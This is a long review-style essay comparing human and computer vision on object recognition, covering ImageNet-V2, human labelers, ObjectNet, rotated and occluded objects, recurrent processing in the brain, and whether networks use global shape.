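By 2019 researchers had been tuning models on the same ImageNet test photographs for almost ten years, so high scores might have come from fitting those particular pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure. They took candidate photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 48 pictures at a time with the definition of one category, and selected every picture that belonged to it. The share of workers who select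 a picture is its selection frequency. The researchers then built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by choosing ten pictures for each of the 1,000 categories, matching the selection frequencies of the original test photographs as closely as they could.

Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original ImageNet test set. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Overfitting to the old test set was an unlikely cause, because the newest models, which had the most opportunity to overfit, lost slightly less than the older ones. The choice of pictures mattered much more. When the researchers instead used the ten candidate images selected most often in each category, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. They concluded that models struggle with slightly "harder" images, but they had no human scores on ImageNet-V2 to show whether people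 also found those images harder.

### Five people learn a thousand categories

The human accuracy scores come from *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020). The five labelers, known as A to E, were all among its co-authors, because few other people would have agreed to learn 1,000 categories and label thousands of pictures.

The human labelers trained on 3,000 photographs from the original ImageNet test set, which they did not use again. For difficult groups such as terriers, monkeys and rays, they practiced on special sets with immediate feedback. They wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar categories apart and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience. During the test, they could look at the guide and at 100 example pictures of each category.

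Top-1 accuracy, the usual ImageNet score, accepts only one answer per picture. This is unfair when a photograph labeled "desk" also shows a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, all of which are ImageNet categories. Some categories also overlap. A "tusker" is any animal with visible tusks, so most pictures of African elephants have two correct names. Multi-label scoring accepts any category that reviewers judge correct. Labelers A, B and C spent three months reviewing 182,597 different predictions by 72 models on 40,683 pictures, and found that 18.2% of the original test photographs had more than one correct label. The median model scored 8.9 points higher under multi-label scoring than under top-1.

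For the test, the team shuffled together 1,000 photographs from each set. The labelers spent a median of 26 seconds and a maximum of 40 minutes on a picture. Afterward they also reviewed the human answers, mixed with model predictions to reduce bias in their own favor.

| Multi-label accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNet-V2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
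| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Labeler A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeler B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeler C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeler D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeler E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

All five people stayed within one percentage point of their original accuracy, while the models lost 5 to 8 points. Labeler D and FixRes make the clearest comparison because they started with almost the same accuracy. Labeler D's error rate rose from 4.3% to 5.2%, while FixRes's rose from 4.5% to 10.4%, even though FixRes had trained on a billion Instagram images.

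With 1,000 pictures per set, the margin of error on one person's change in accuracy is about 1.6 points either way. A person's true accuracy could therefore have fallen by 2 points, but a drop as large as the models' is not plausible. People's lead over the models was much less certain on the original photographs. The best labeler beat the best model with a *p*-value of 0.037, which is weak evidence because that labeler was the best of five.

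Three of the five labelers had already seen the test pictures and their labels during the first review. They waited six months before training began, and D and E, who had seen none of the pictures, did about as well. A bigger limitation is that the five labelers represent ordinary viewers poorly. An untrained person may never have heard of some of the categories, and the observers in the 16-category experiments saw each picture for only 200 ms. Shankar and colleagues measured what a few motivated people can do with a reference book and no time limit. They suggested testing whether less practiced labelers' accuracy would be just as stable across the two sets, but had not done so.

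### Harder for whom?

Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of why accuracy drops so regularly from one set to the other. Each picture has a difficulty, each model has a skill *s*, and accuracy is

Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the pictures' difficulty and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A harder set has a higher μ, which lowers everyone's accuracy. Two observers who start level should then finish level. Labeler D and FixRes did not, so a single scale of difficulty can't describe both people and models. Whatever makes the new photographs harder for models barely affects trained people.

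That doesn't make the two sets equally easy for everybody. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching of selection frequencies had gone wrong. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so a mediocre picture could get a high selection frequency by luck. The Flickr candidates included more mediocre pictures than ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered theirs, so more of the lucky ones ended up in the new set. In a simplified version of the process, the new set is a mixture in which

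(α + β) / (*n* + α + β)

of the pictures resemble the unfiltered candidates, where *n* is the number of workers per picture and α and β describe the quality of the candidates. With ten workers and α = β = 2, the share is 4/14, or 29%.

When 40 new workers judged each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this difference, which left only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point accuracy drop unexplained.

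Crowdworkers were slightly less likely to agree that the new pictures matched their labels, yet the trained labelers named them as accurately as the ImageNet pictures. The results can differ because a worker who is unsure what counts as a throne may leave a picture unselected, whereas a labeler can look up the category and study the picture for a minute. There is slight evidence that the labelers needed more time for the new pictures, since their median time was a minute or less on 714 of them, compared with 756 of the ImageNet pictures. The correction helps explain why models do worse on ImageNet-V2, but it doesn't make their drop unavoidable, because the pictures contain enough information for people to name them.

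Single-label scoring also accounts for some of the drop. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that nearly 48% of ImageNet-V2 images have two or more valid labels, and *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the top-1 drop to such images rather than to real failures. This is probably right for top-1 accuracy, but Shankar and colleagues had already used multi-label scoring, and the models they tested still lost 5 to 8 points.

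### Dogs and other difficulties

The labelers made many of their errors on animals. ImageNet has 410 categories of organisms, 118 of them dog breeds, and 590 categories of objects. When Shankar and colleagues counted only the objects, the labelers' accuracy rose by more than 3 points on average, while FixRes's accuracy fell by half a point. On objects alone, the best labeler beat the best model by 4 points on the original photographs and by nearly 11 points on the new ones.

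All five people misclassified the same ten pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misclassified the same 27, of which 19 showed objects, including a cup and a nail. Only two pictures, both of dogs, were on both lists. As with distorted images, the hardest pictures for people were mostly not the hardest for models. But people made these errors largely because they lacked specialist knowledge, so we can learn little from them about how people see.

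### The mistakes that remained by 2022

Two years later, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined the errors of a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters. Under multi-label scoring, the model had made 676 apparent mistakes on about 20,000 original ImageNet photographs. Five of the researchers reviewed them all and discussed any new prediction on which they disagreed. The title comes from a picture of an unbaked bagel, which was labeled "dough" but which the model called a bagel. In another picture, the model answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The reviewers recognized a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis, and found that the model was right.

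About 44% of the apparent mistakes turned out to be correct answers, unclear cases or faulty labels. The team sorted the remaining 378 by type:

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar categories | 64.0% | A wall clock called a sundial |
| Naming a similar category because the right one isn't in ImageNet | 14.3% | A chinchilla called a hamster |
| Apparently relying on surroundings or another misleading cue | 13.8% | A desk with a screen and mouse but no computer, called a desktop computer |
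| Failing on an unusual example of a category | 7.9% | An odd-looking stove called a hamper |

The reviewers judged 40.7% of the 378 mistakes to be major, meaning that a person who knew the categories would find the answer obviously wrong. In one, a piece of dough was labeled a jigsaw puzzle. These judgments are subjective, and the reviewers were not experts on animals. They also looked only at pictures that the models got wrong according to the existing labels, so they would have missed any faulty label that the models reproduced.

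The team then used the updated labels to rescore Labeler E, the best labeler from 2020, and compared the result with those of this transformer and Greedy Soups, a more accurate model.

| Accuracy (%) on the 1,000 original photographs | All | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Soups | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Vision transformer, 3 billion parameters | 97.8 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| Labeler E | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |

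Both models were now ahead overall. On objects, the person still led Greedy Soups by about one picture in 590, so a few faulty labels could reverse the order. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller) reports a label error rate of at least 6% for ImageNet. That is far larger than any difference between these scores, so the comparison depends on how carefully people have corrected the labels.

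The comparison also covers only the original photographs, which resemble the models' training data. Vasudevan and colleagues ran the transformer on ImageNet-V2, where it made over 900 apparent mistakes. In a sample of 100, 47 were not real mistakes, and the rest were similar in type and severity to those on the original photographs. They did not compare the transformer with people on ImageNet-V2, so their results can't show whether newer models had become as stable as the 2020 labelers.

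A small test set drawn from the major mistakes contains 68 pictures that at least three of four strong models had got wrong. CoCa got 42 right after further training on ImageNet. Without that training it got 24, more than any of the other three models used to choose the pictures, although its overall accuracy was the lowest of the four. Overall accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how often a model made mistakes that people find obvious.

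### Household objects in unexpected places

ImageNet-V2 was meant to resemble ImageNet, while *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) was designed to differ from it in controlled ways. People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a sensible place, so a model can learn to depend on those regularities. The researchers paid nearly 6,000 crowdworkers to photograph objects in their own homes. An app assigned each worker a random room, object orientation and camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). The team discarded about half of the pictures, leaving 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object. Of those kinds, 113 are also in ImageNet.

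On the 113 ObjectNet categories that are also in ImageNet, models trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than they did on the same categories in ImageNet. ResNet-152 got 29% right with one guess. Its accuracy differed by 15 points between the best and worst backgrounds, and by 20 between the best and worst rotations. Further training on 64 ObjectNet pictures per category raised its accuracy only to 50%.

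Human accuracy on ObjectNet is reported to be around 95%, but there is little evidence for this figure. Barbu and colleagues gave it in one sentence, as a preliminary result from seven annotators who said which objects were present in a scene. This may be easier than the models' task, because a person who can list several objects doesn't have to guess which one the photographer meant. Borji (2020) objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* that the models had been given whole scenes containing several objects. When he isolated the object first, the models recovered 10 to 15 points of their reported loss in accuracy, but most of the loss remained.

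*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* provides better evidence about ordinary viewers. In one experiment, 25 people with no special training looked at ObjectNet photographs for as long as they liked and could type any name. They were right on 94% of whole photographs and 96% of isolated objects, while CoCa scored 70% and 75%. The experimenters used only pictures that eight volunteers had all named correctly, which favors people. In another experiment, people saw each picture for 200 ms and chose from ten categories. They scored 92%, and CoCa did about equally well. The size of the human lead on ObjectNet therefore depends heavily on the time limit and the available answers.

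The strongest recent models have probably closed much of the original gap. Meta's model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) averaged 86.6% on a group of ImageNet robustness tests without training on ImageNet's labels. *IronViT* (September 2026) still found that this model and SigLIP2, another model trained on images and text, had the highest average accuracy across ImageNet and four variants, which included ImageNet-V2 but not ObjectNet. Averages over several test sets can't be compared directly with people's 95% on ObjectNet, but a model with such an average is unlikely to score close to ResNet-152's 29%.

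In the ten-category test of the Plymouth experiments, people were still far better than the models at recognizing plates, vases and baskets, except that CoCa beat people on baskets. The experimenters suggest that people recognize such objects by their three-dimensional form. A plate is a circle from above and a thin strip from the side, so a model that relies on flat patterns would have trouble with it. The experimenters did not test this explanation.

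## Viewing time and recurrent processing

In many of these experiments, people saw each picture for only 200 ms. According to a common hypothesis in vision science, a first forward sweep of signals reaches the higher visual areas within about 100 ms, which is usually enough to recognize an object in plain view. If the object is partly covered or in an odd position, the first sweep gives a poor result, and recurrent processing improves it over roughly the next 100 ms. If this is right, shortening the viewing time should reduce people's accuracy much more on hard pictures than on easy ones, and make people more like standard networks, which have only the forward sweep.

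### Rotated objects

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested both predictions in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered three-dimensional computer models of 51 kinds of object, including a stretcher, a violin and a jellyfish, each upright and in 180 random rotations, without a background. For each object, they kept the upright view, one rotated view that Noisy Student, the top network in the 2021 benchmark, named correctly, and one that it got wrong. Noisy Student named six of the objects correctly in every rotation, so the final set had 147 pictures.

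Observers chose between the correct name and a wrong one, which also came from Noisy Student's guesses. Random guessing would be right half the time. Of the 24 observers, 12 saw each picture for 40 ms and 12 for 150 ms, followed by half a second of flickering checkerboard as a mask. They later saw the same pictures with no time limit and took 2 seconds on average to answer.

| Accuracy (%) | Upright | Rotated |
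|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With no time limit, rotation didn't affect people, while the vision networks lost more than 30 points. At 40 ms, people did about as badly on rotated objects as the networks. The comparison between 40 and 150 ms is the cleanest because both groups were seeing the pictures for the first time and saw the two names only afterward. In the untimed test, people had already seen the pictures and the names were on the screen from the start, which may explain part of the last 10 points.

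Noisy Student had failed on nearly half of the rotated pictures, so the test might have been unfair to networks. To check this, Ollikka and colleagues looked only at the rotated pictures that Noisy Student had named correctly. People with no time limit got nearly all of them right, while the five networks averaged 80% and SWAG scored 82%. Pictures that one network names correctly are probably easier than average for the others, which makes this a demanding test of the human lead. The lead without a time limit is therefore not a result of how the pictures were selected.

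The match between networks and people who see an image only briefly is less certain, because the networks' overall score depends on how many of the pictures had fooled Noisy Student. On those pictures, the five networks averaged 54%, barely better than guessing, whereas people did about equally well whether or not a picture had fooled it. In earlier work, Noisy Student failed on only 14.5% of random poses. If the same share of the test pictures had fooled it, the five networks would have averaged about 76%, better than people at 40 ms and worse than people at 150 ms.

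People who saw the images for only 40 ms also made different mistakes from the networks, whose errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's. All the networks called the stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognized it from its overall structure. People had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, which has a similar outline, but the networks could use the surface pattern. Some of the agreement between networks arose because the images were deliberately chosen to include some that are easy for a network and some that are hard, which raises kappa. But the images did not divide into easy and hard in the same way for people, so the difference in errors is real.

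Gemini 1.5 Flash recognized rotated objects almost as well as people who had no time limit. It had to answer in one or two words, so it had little room to reason in writing. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that it may have compared both names with the picture, as people can, or trained on more suitable data. In either case, a machine doesn't need a human-like second look to recognize rotated objects.

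### Minimum viewing time

In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured how hard a photograph is to recognize by its minimum viewing time, the shortest display after which most people can name the object. They showed 4,771 photographs from ImageNet and ObjectNet to Mechanical Turk workers for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask. The workers then chose the object's category from 50 options. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration, giving 200,382 answers.

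Easy photographs account for nearly 90% of a model's score on ImageNet and ObjectNet. The two datasets are about equally hard for people, even though models do much worse on ObjectNet. Most models were much less accurate on photographs with long minimum viewing times, while people in a laboratory version of the test still named nearly all of them after 10 seconds. In most model families, larger versions narrowed the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet mainly on easy photographs, but CLIP models also narrowed it on hard ones.

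A ResNet-50 also showed more signs of difficulty with photographs that people needed longer to recognize. It learned them later in training, reached its final prediction in later layers, and could be made to misclassify them with smaller changes. Using all three measures to sort photographs into short, medium and long viewing times gave the right answer 47.7% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing, so what is hard for people only partly overlaps with what is hard for the network.

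Minimum viewing time is a rough measure for any single photograph, because one inattentive viewer out of seven can raise it to the next duration tested. The shortest durations are also unreliable in online experiments, where workers were about twice as accurate at 17 ms as people in the laboratory, probably because slow monitors kept the image on screen for longer.

### Partly hidden objects

The review *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* reports that functional MRI shows little difference between responses to covered and uncovered objects in the brain areas that recognize objects. But functional MRI is too slow to show how the response develops. If recurrent processing fills in what is missing, the response that identifies the object should appear later when the object is covered, and a mask shown early enough should prevent that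 response.

Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, showed 21 people random fragments of pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles. When no mask followed, people chose the right category 80% of the time with about 35% of the object visible and 59% of the time with about 10% visible, compared with 20% for guessing. In other trials, a noise mask appeared 25 to 150 ms after the picture appeared. The mask greatly reduced accuracy on fragments at intervals of up to 100 ms, but it affected whole objects only at the shortest intervals. Masking had the same effect on new, invented shapes, so the effect didn't depend on long experience with a category.

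The team also had recordings from electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients who had looked at similar fragments. Signals that distinguished categories came later for fragments than for whole objects, and the timing varied from picture to picture. The signal peaked at 206 ms for one view of an object and at 248 ms for another view of the same object. In 33 other people who saw the same pictures, masking impaired recognition more for those that had produced later signals. The correlation was only 0.37, but the researchers had a single recording of each picture, from two electrodes, and had to compare different groups of people.

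Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, measured the delay with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Fifteen people saw images of a camel, deer, car or motorcycle for 34 ms each, with black circles covering 0%, 60% or 80% of the object. A classifier then predicted from the MEG signals, millisecond by millisecond, which object the person had seen.

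| | Uncovered | 60% covered |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier first beats chance | 79 ms | 123 ms |
| Classifier is most accurate | 139 ms | 199 ms |

A weaker signal could also make a classifier succeed later. To rule this out, the researchers trained the classifier on uncovered objects and tested it on covered ones, and vice versa. The results suggested that the signal was delayed rather than weakened. With 80% of the object covered, the classifier never beat chance, although people still did.

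In half of the trials, a mask followed the picture after a gap of 17 ms. The mask had no measurable effect on uncovered objects, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance for objects that were 60% covered. People's accuracy followed the same pattern. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* reports that covering an object causes a delay of 50 to 100 ms across several studies.

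### Late answers in the monkey brain

*Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution of core object recognition* (Kar, Kubilius and colleagues, 2019) compared AlexNet's accuracy on 1,320 images with that of 88 people and two monkeys, who saw each image for 100 ms. The comparison identified 266 "challenge" images, on which people and monkeys did far better than AlexNet, and 149 "control" images, on which all three did well. The monkeys were about equally accurate on the two sets, so the challenge images were hard for AlexNet but not especially hard for the monkeys.

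The team then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. For each image, they found when a simple classifier could identify the object from this activity as accurately as the monkey did. The median time was 115 ms for control images and 145 ms for challenge images. The neurons started responding to both sets at the same time, so the extra 30 ms did not come from slower input. The delay was about the same when the monkeys viewed the images without a task.

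AlexNet's internal activity predicted 44% of the explainable variation in the neurons' early responses, but less than 20% in their later responses, when the answers to many challenge images emerged. The later responses therefore seem to involve processing that AlexNet lacks.

A delay alone doesn't show where the extra processing happens. In a follow-up, Kar's team used drugs to partly inactivate the monkeys' ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a frontal brain area with connections to and from the visual areas. According to *Neural pathway crucial to successful rapid object recognition in primates*, from MIT News, both the monkeys' accuracy and the activity in their temporal cortex got worse, especially for the images that had taken longer to solve. This is stronger evidence than a delay because the experimenters changed the feedback itself. A general loss of attention seems a less likely explanation,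 since the monkeys had originally found these images about as easy as the others.

### What a mask interrupts

The masking experiments rest on the assumption that a mask stops recurrent processing but spares the first forward sweep. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, which also uses masks, notes that feedforward and recurrent activity soon overlap in space and time. An older theory explains masking without recurrence, proposing that signals from the mask travel through a faster channel and disrupt the slower signals from the object.

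Rajaei and colleagues reject this theory because their mask had no effect on recognition of uncovered objects. *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014) adds that masks do disrupt the forward sweep, but at much shorter intervals than its experiments used. Neither argument quite settles the matter for accuracy, because people can lose some information about an easy picture and still name it. Suppose a mask lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 for every picture. Accuracy would then fall from 99% to 97% on an easy picture and from 70% to 46% on a hard one.

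The rotated objects show that this problem isn't just theoretical. Cutting the display from 150 to 40 ms cost people 8 points on upright objects and 19 on rotated ones. In log-odds, the losses are about 1.7 and 1.2, so the extra cost of rotation disappears. (The first figure is imprecise, because accuracy on upright objects started so close to 100%.)

Kar and colleagues answer the objection better, because their two sets of images were about equally easy to begin with. They repeated the task with a mask and measured accuracy with *d*′, where 0 means guessing. When images were shown for 67 ms, *d*′ was 0.81 lower for challenge images than for control images. At 267 ms there was no difference. A mask that removed the same amount of information from every image would not produce this result.

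Wolff and colleagues argue that a brief display may also give people less detail to work with, regardless of what happens in the brain afterward. That can't fully explain the results for fragments, because Tang and colleagues found that longer displays improved accuracy only slightly when no mask followed. People evidently got enough detail from a very short display if nothing interrupted them.

### Whether depth can replace recurrence

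The activity of a recurrent layer at one step depends on its own activity at the step before:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*W* *h*ₜ₋₁, *x*),

where *h*ₜ is the activity at step *t*, *W* holds the weights of the connections within the layer, *x* is the input from the layer below and *f* is a nonlinear function. After three steps this becomes

*h*₃ = *f*(*W* *f*(*W* *f*(*W* *h*₀, *x*), *x*), *x*),

which is also what a feedforward network with three layers computes if every layer has the same weights and receives the same input. Any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be "unrolled" into a feedforward one in this way. A feedforward network's success on hard pictures therefore doesn't show that the brain manages without recurrence, and a recurrent network's success doesn't show that recurrence is necessary.

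Tang and colleagues added recurrent connections to the top of AlexNet, which had done much worse than people on fragments of objects, and set the weights so that the activity for each whole object was a stable state. When the network saw a fragment, its activity drifted toward one of these states, and its accuracy rose significantly, to 57%. A mask that arrived after 2 steps lowered accuracy to 37%. The network may have had an advantage over people, because its recurrent weights came from the whole versions of these same objects, which people had not seen before the experiment. But training the original AlexNet further on those whole objects didn't help it recognize heavily occluded ones, so the recurrent connections themselves helped.

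The model in Rajaei and colleagues' study shows the problem more directly. It matched people on covered objects, while AlexNet fell well short. But the model was a standard 152-layer ResNet that the researchers had redescribed as five layers with loops. It needed 13 rounds of processing to match people when 60% of the object was covered, and 43 rounds at 80%. The researchers themselves think its advantage over AlexNet came from the number of processing steps.

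Kar and colleagues also found that depth could partly substitute for recurrence. Networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late brain responses better than eight-layer networks did, and they failed on fewer images. The images they still got wrong took the monkeys' brains even longer to solve. A small recurrent network called CORnet also predicted the late responses better than the eight-layer networks did, although the related CORnet-S made errors no more humanlike than ResNet-50's.

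A standard feedforward network can't spend longer on a harder picture. Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, let a recurrent network stop as soon as the entropy of its category probabilities fell below a threshold, meaning that the probability was concentrated enough on one answer. They compared the number of steps the network took with the reaction times of 20 people who sorted 96 photographs into animate and inanimate objects. To make the comparison with feedforward networks fair, they added outputs at those networks' intermediate layers so that they could stop early too.

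The best recurrent network predicted human reaction times better than every feedforward network, including an unrolled copy that performed the same sequence of operations with separate weights for each step, which gave it 213 million parameters instead of 29 million. Other people's reaction times still predicted a person's better than any network did. No feedforward network predicted them reliably better than a recurrent network with random weights in all but its outputs, so the advantage may not come entirely from what the best recurrent network learned about objects. The photographs showed objects clearly on a plain background, so the experiment didn't test whether recurrence helps with degraded pictures.

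Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) tested this in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, with nine recurrent networks, six feedforward networks and 218 people. They altered pictures from eight categories in 16 ways, such as covering or deleting 40% or 80% of the object, adding a cluttered background, or scrambling the coarse or fine detail. People saw each picture for 50 ms, with or without a mask. The mask significantly reduced accuracy only on the harder alterations, and people were slowest on the alterations where it reduced accuracy most. By the usual reasoning, these pictures require recurrent processing, so recurrent networks should have had an advantage on them.

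Larger networks were more accurate, and after controlling for size, recurrence made no significant difference to accuracy. The most accurate network, VGG-16, was feedforward and also the largest. Recurrence didn't make the pattern of categories that a network confused more humanlike either. In trials without a mask, when people can make full use of recurrent processing, the average correlation with human confusions was 0.30 for recurrent networks and 0.36 for feedforward ones. Two halves of the human data correlated at only 0.36, so the experiment couldn't have shown a much better match than the feedforward networks achieved. Among the recurrent networks, the larger ones were less humanlike.

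These networks ran for only five steps and had trained on unaltered objects, so they may have been under little pressure to learn to fill in missing parts. Maniquet and colleagues suggest training networks on pictures that require recurrent processing, which might reveal differences that their experiment could not.

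## Global shape and local features

When part of an object is hidden, people can often name it from how the visible parts fit together. A network might classify the same object from the shape of one part, such as a hoof or a handle, wherever that part appears. Relying on shape more than texture, using local pieces of an outline, and using configural shape (the arrangement of the parts) are separate abilities, and a model can have the first two without the third.

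A model could classify cats by bits of outline, such as pointed ears and a curled tail, and ignore both fur and position. It would label a cat's shape filled with elephant skin "cat" every time, so its shape bias would be 100%. It would still use that label if the outline were cut up and the tail placed between the ears. The usual shape-bias test would not reveal that the model ignores how the parts are arranged, because the test's pictures leave the arrangement intact.

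Shape bias also excludes every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. A model that names the shape in 10 of 1,000 pictures and the texture in none scores 100%, despite getting the other 990 wrong. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues object that the score rises whenever a model gets worse at texture, even if it gets no better at shape.

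### Cutting up silhouettes

*Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks trained on photographs became sensitive to shape and could explain people's shape judgments on several sets of pictures.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, suspected that this sensitivity was only local. They showed 40 black silhouettes to VGG-19, a CNN, and its top five guesses included the right name for 20 of them. It mistook a bear drawn mostly with straight edges for a "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which also have straight edges but look nothing like a bear.

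They then altered six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognized: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version they moved the parts around but kept most of the local curves. In the other they kept the overall shape but made the edge jagged, like a saw's. Ten people wrote down what they saw in the first version, and ten others did the same for the second. The human results for intact shapes come from 24 other silhouettes.

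| | Intact | Parts rearranged | Jagged edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1 second | 97% | 28% | 92% |
| People, no time limit | 95% | 37% | 97% |
| VGG-19, right name in its top five | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

People and the network each did badly on the version that the other did well on. If one alteration had simply damaged the pictures more, both should have done worse on that version. But the test used only six pictures and one network, and it is easier to be right within five guesses than with one. Rearranging the parts also more than halved the probability that VGG-19 gave to the right name. People did notice the parts, and one described the rearranged violin as "some pieces of a broken guitar", which is sensible but counts as an error.

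The jagged edges may have added a misleading local cue as well as removing useful ones. VGG-19 often classified these silhouettes as poodles or other curly-haired dogs, so it probably responded to the teeth as it does to fur. A slight blur would smooth the teeth away, and Wolff and colleagues found that blur made CLIP's errors more humanlike. Some of VGG-19's failure may therefore come from receiving more fine detail than people use.

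Baker and Elder (2022) ran a cleaner test in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*. They cut animal silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped one half from left to right and rejoined the halves so that the outline stayed continuous. An animal's head might sit above its tail, for example. People recognized these "Frankenstein" animals significantly less often than intact ones, while the networks did about equally well on both. Networks remained insensitive to how the halves were arranged even when they had recurrent connections, were vision transformers or were trained on restyled pictures to increase shape bias.

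The effect on people varied widely between animals. For a later brain-recording experiment in *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials*, Samet (2025) chose some silhouettes for which flipping had lowered human accuracy by 23 to 50%, and others for which the average loss was 1.4%. Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, which may account for some of the weak effects.

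According to Samet, however, turning the silhouettes upside down impaired the networks' performance even more than people's, perhaps because it changes the direction of every local curve. Samet's own brain recordings suggest that people use both kinds of shape information. Changes to local curves mainly affected brief responses at the back of the brain, while changes to the arrangement affected longer-lasting responses in the right temporal cortex.

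### Objects in fragments

Another way to test whether an observer combines local pieces is to remove most of the outline. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) used either dots or short lines placed along an object's contours. Both show where the contour runs, but only the lines show its direction. Contour integration, the process of joining separate pieces into a continuous outline, works best when neighboring pieces line up, so an observer who uses it should do better with lines.

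The researchers used 48 everyday objects in 12 categories and nine levels of fragmentation, from 12% to 100% of the pieces that would fit without overlapping. Fifty people saw each picture for 200 ms, followed by a mask. Half of them saw dots and half saw lines. The pictures became more complete as the session went on, so another ten people took a control version to check whether practice had helped.

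The 1,038 models ranged from small networks that the team trained itself to models trained on over 5 billion images. Many had no suitable output categories, and those that did were barely better than guessing. The team therefore fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal activity, using 120 other fragmented pictures. The study's fitted curves give the following approximate accuracies:

| Pieces shown | People | Models with a fitted classifier | Models without one |
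|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

Guessing would give 8%. With few pieces, the average model with a fitted classifier did about as well as people, but it improved much less with each additional piece.

Models trained on more images did much better (correlation 0.81), and model design mattered little by comparison. Models began to approach human accuracy only at about 5 billion training images. GPT-4o, a chat-type VLM that was not among the 1,038 models, came close to human accuracy without a fitted classifier.

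People were clearly more accurate with lines than with dots, and the models were too, to a lesser degree. Models with a larger advantage for lines were more accurate overall and tended to have more training data. Lonnqvist and colleagues concluded that models learn contour integration from data and that contour integration underlies humanlike recognition.

The evidence doesn't fully support the second conclusion. A model that guesses on both kinds of picture can't show an advantage for lines, so the advantage is almost bound to correlate somewhat with overall accuracy. A line also shows the direction of the outline at one spot, which could help a model even if it never connects that line to the next.

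To test cause and effect, the team trained small ResNet-18 networks on fragmented pictures as well as ordinary ones. These networks became better at recognizing fragments and slightly worse at full-color pictures. They had a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50 trained on restyled photographs, but so did networks trained with dots alone. The higher shape bias may therefore come from training on pictures without texture rather than from learning to join lines.

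A year later, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same team, described the results more skeptically. It reports that all the networks perform far worse than people on fragmented pictures, and that their humanlike contour integration appears only at coarse scales and seems unrelated to their general ability to recognize objects. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim about the largest models. In both accounts, though, most networks recognize whole objects well but can do little with fragments.

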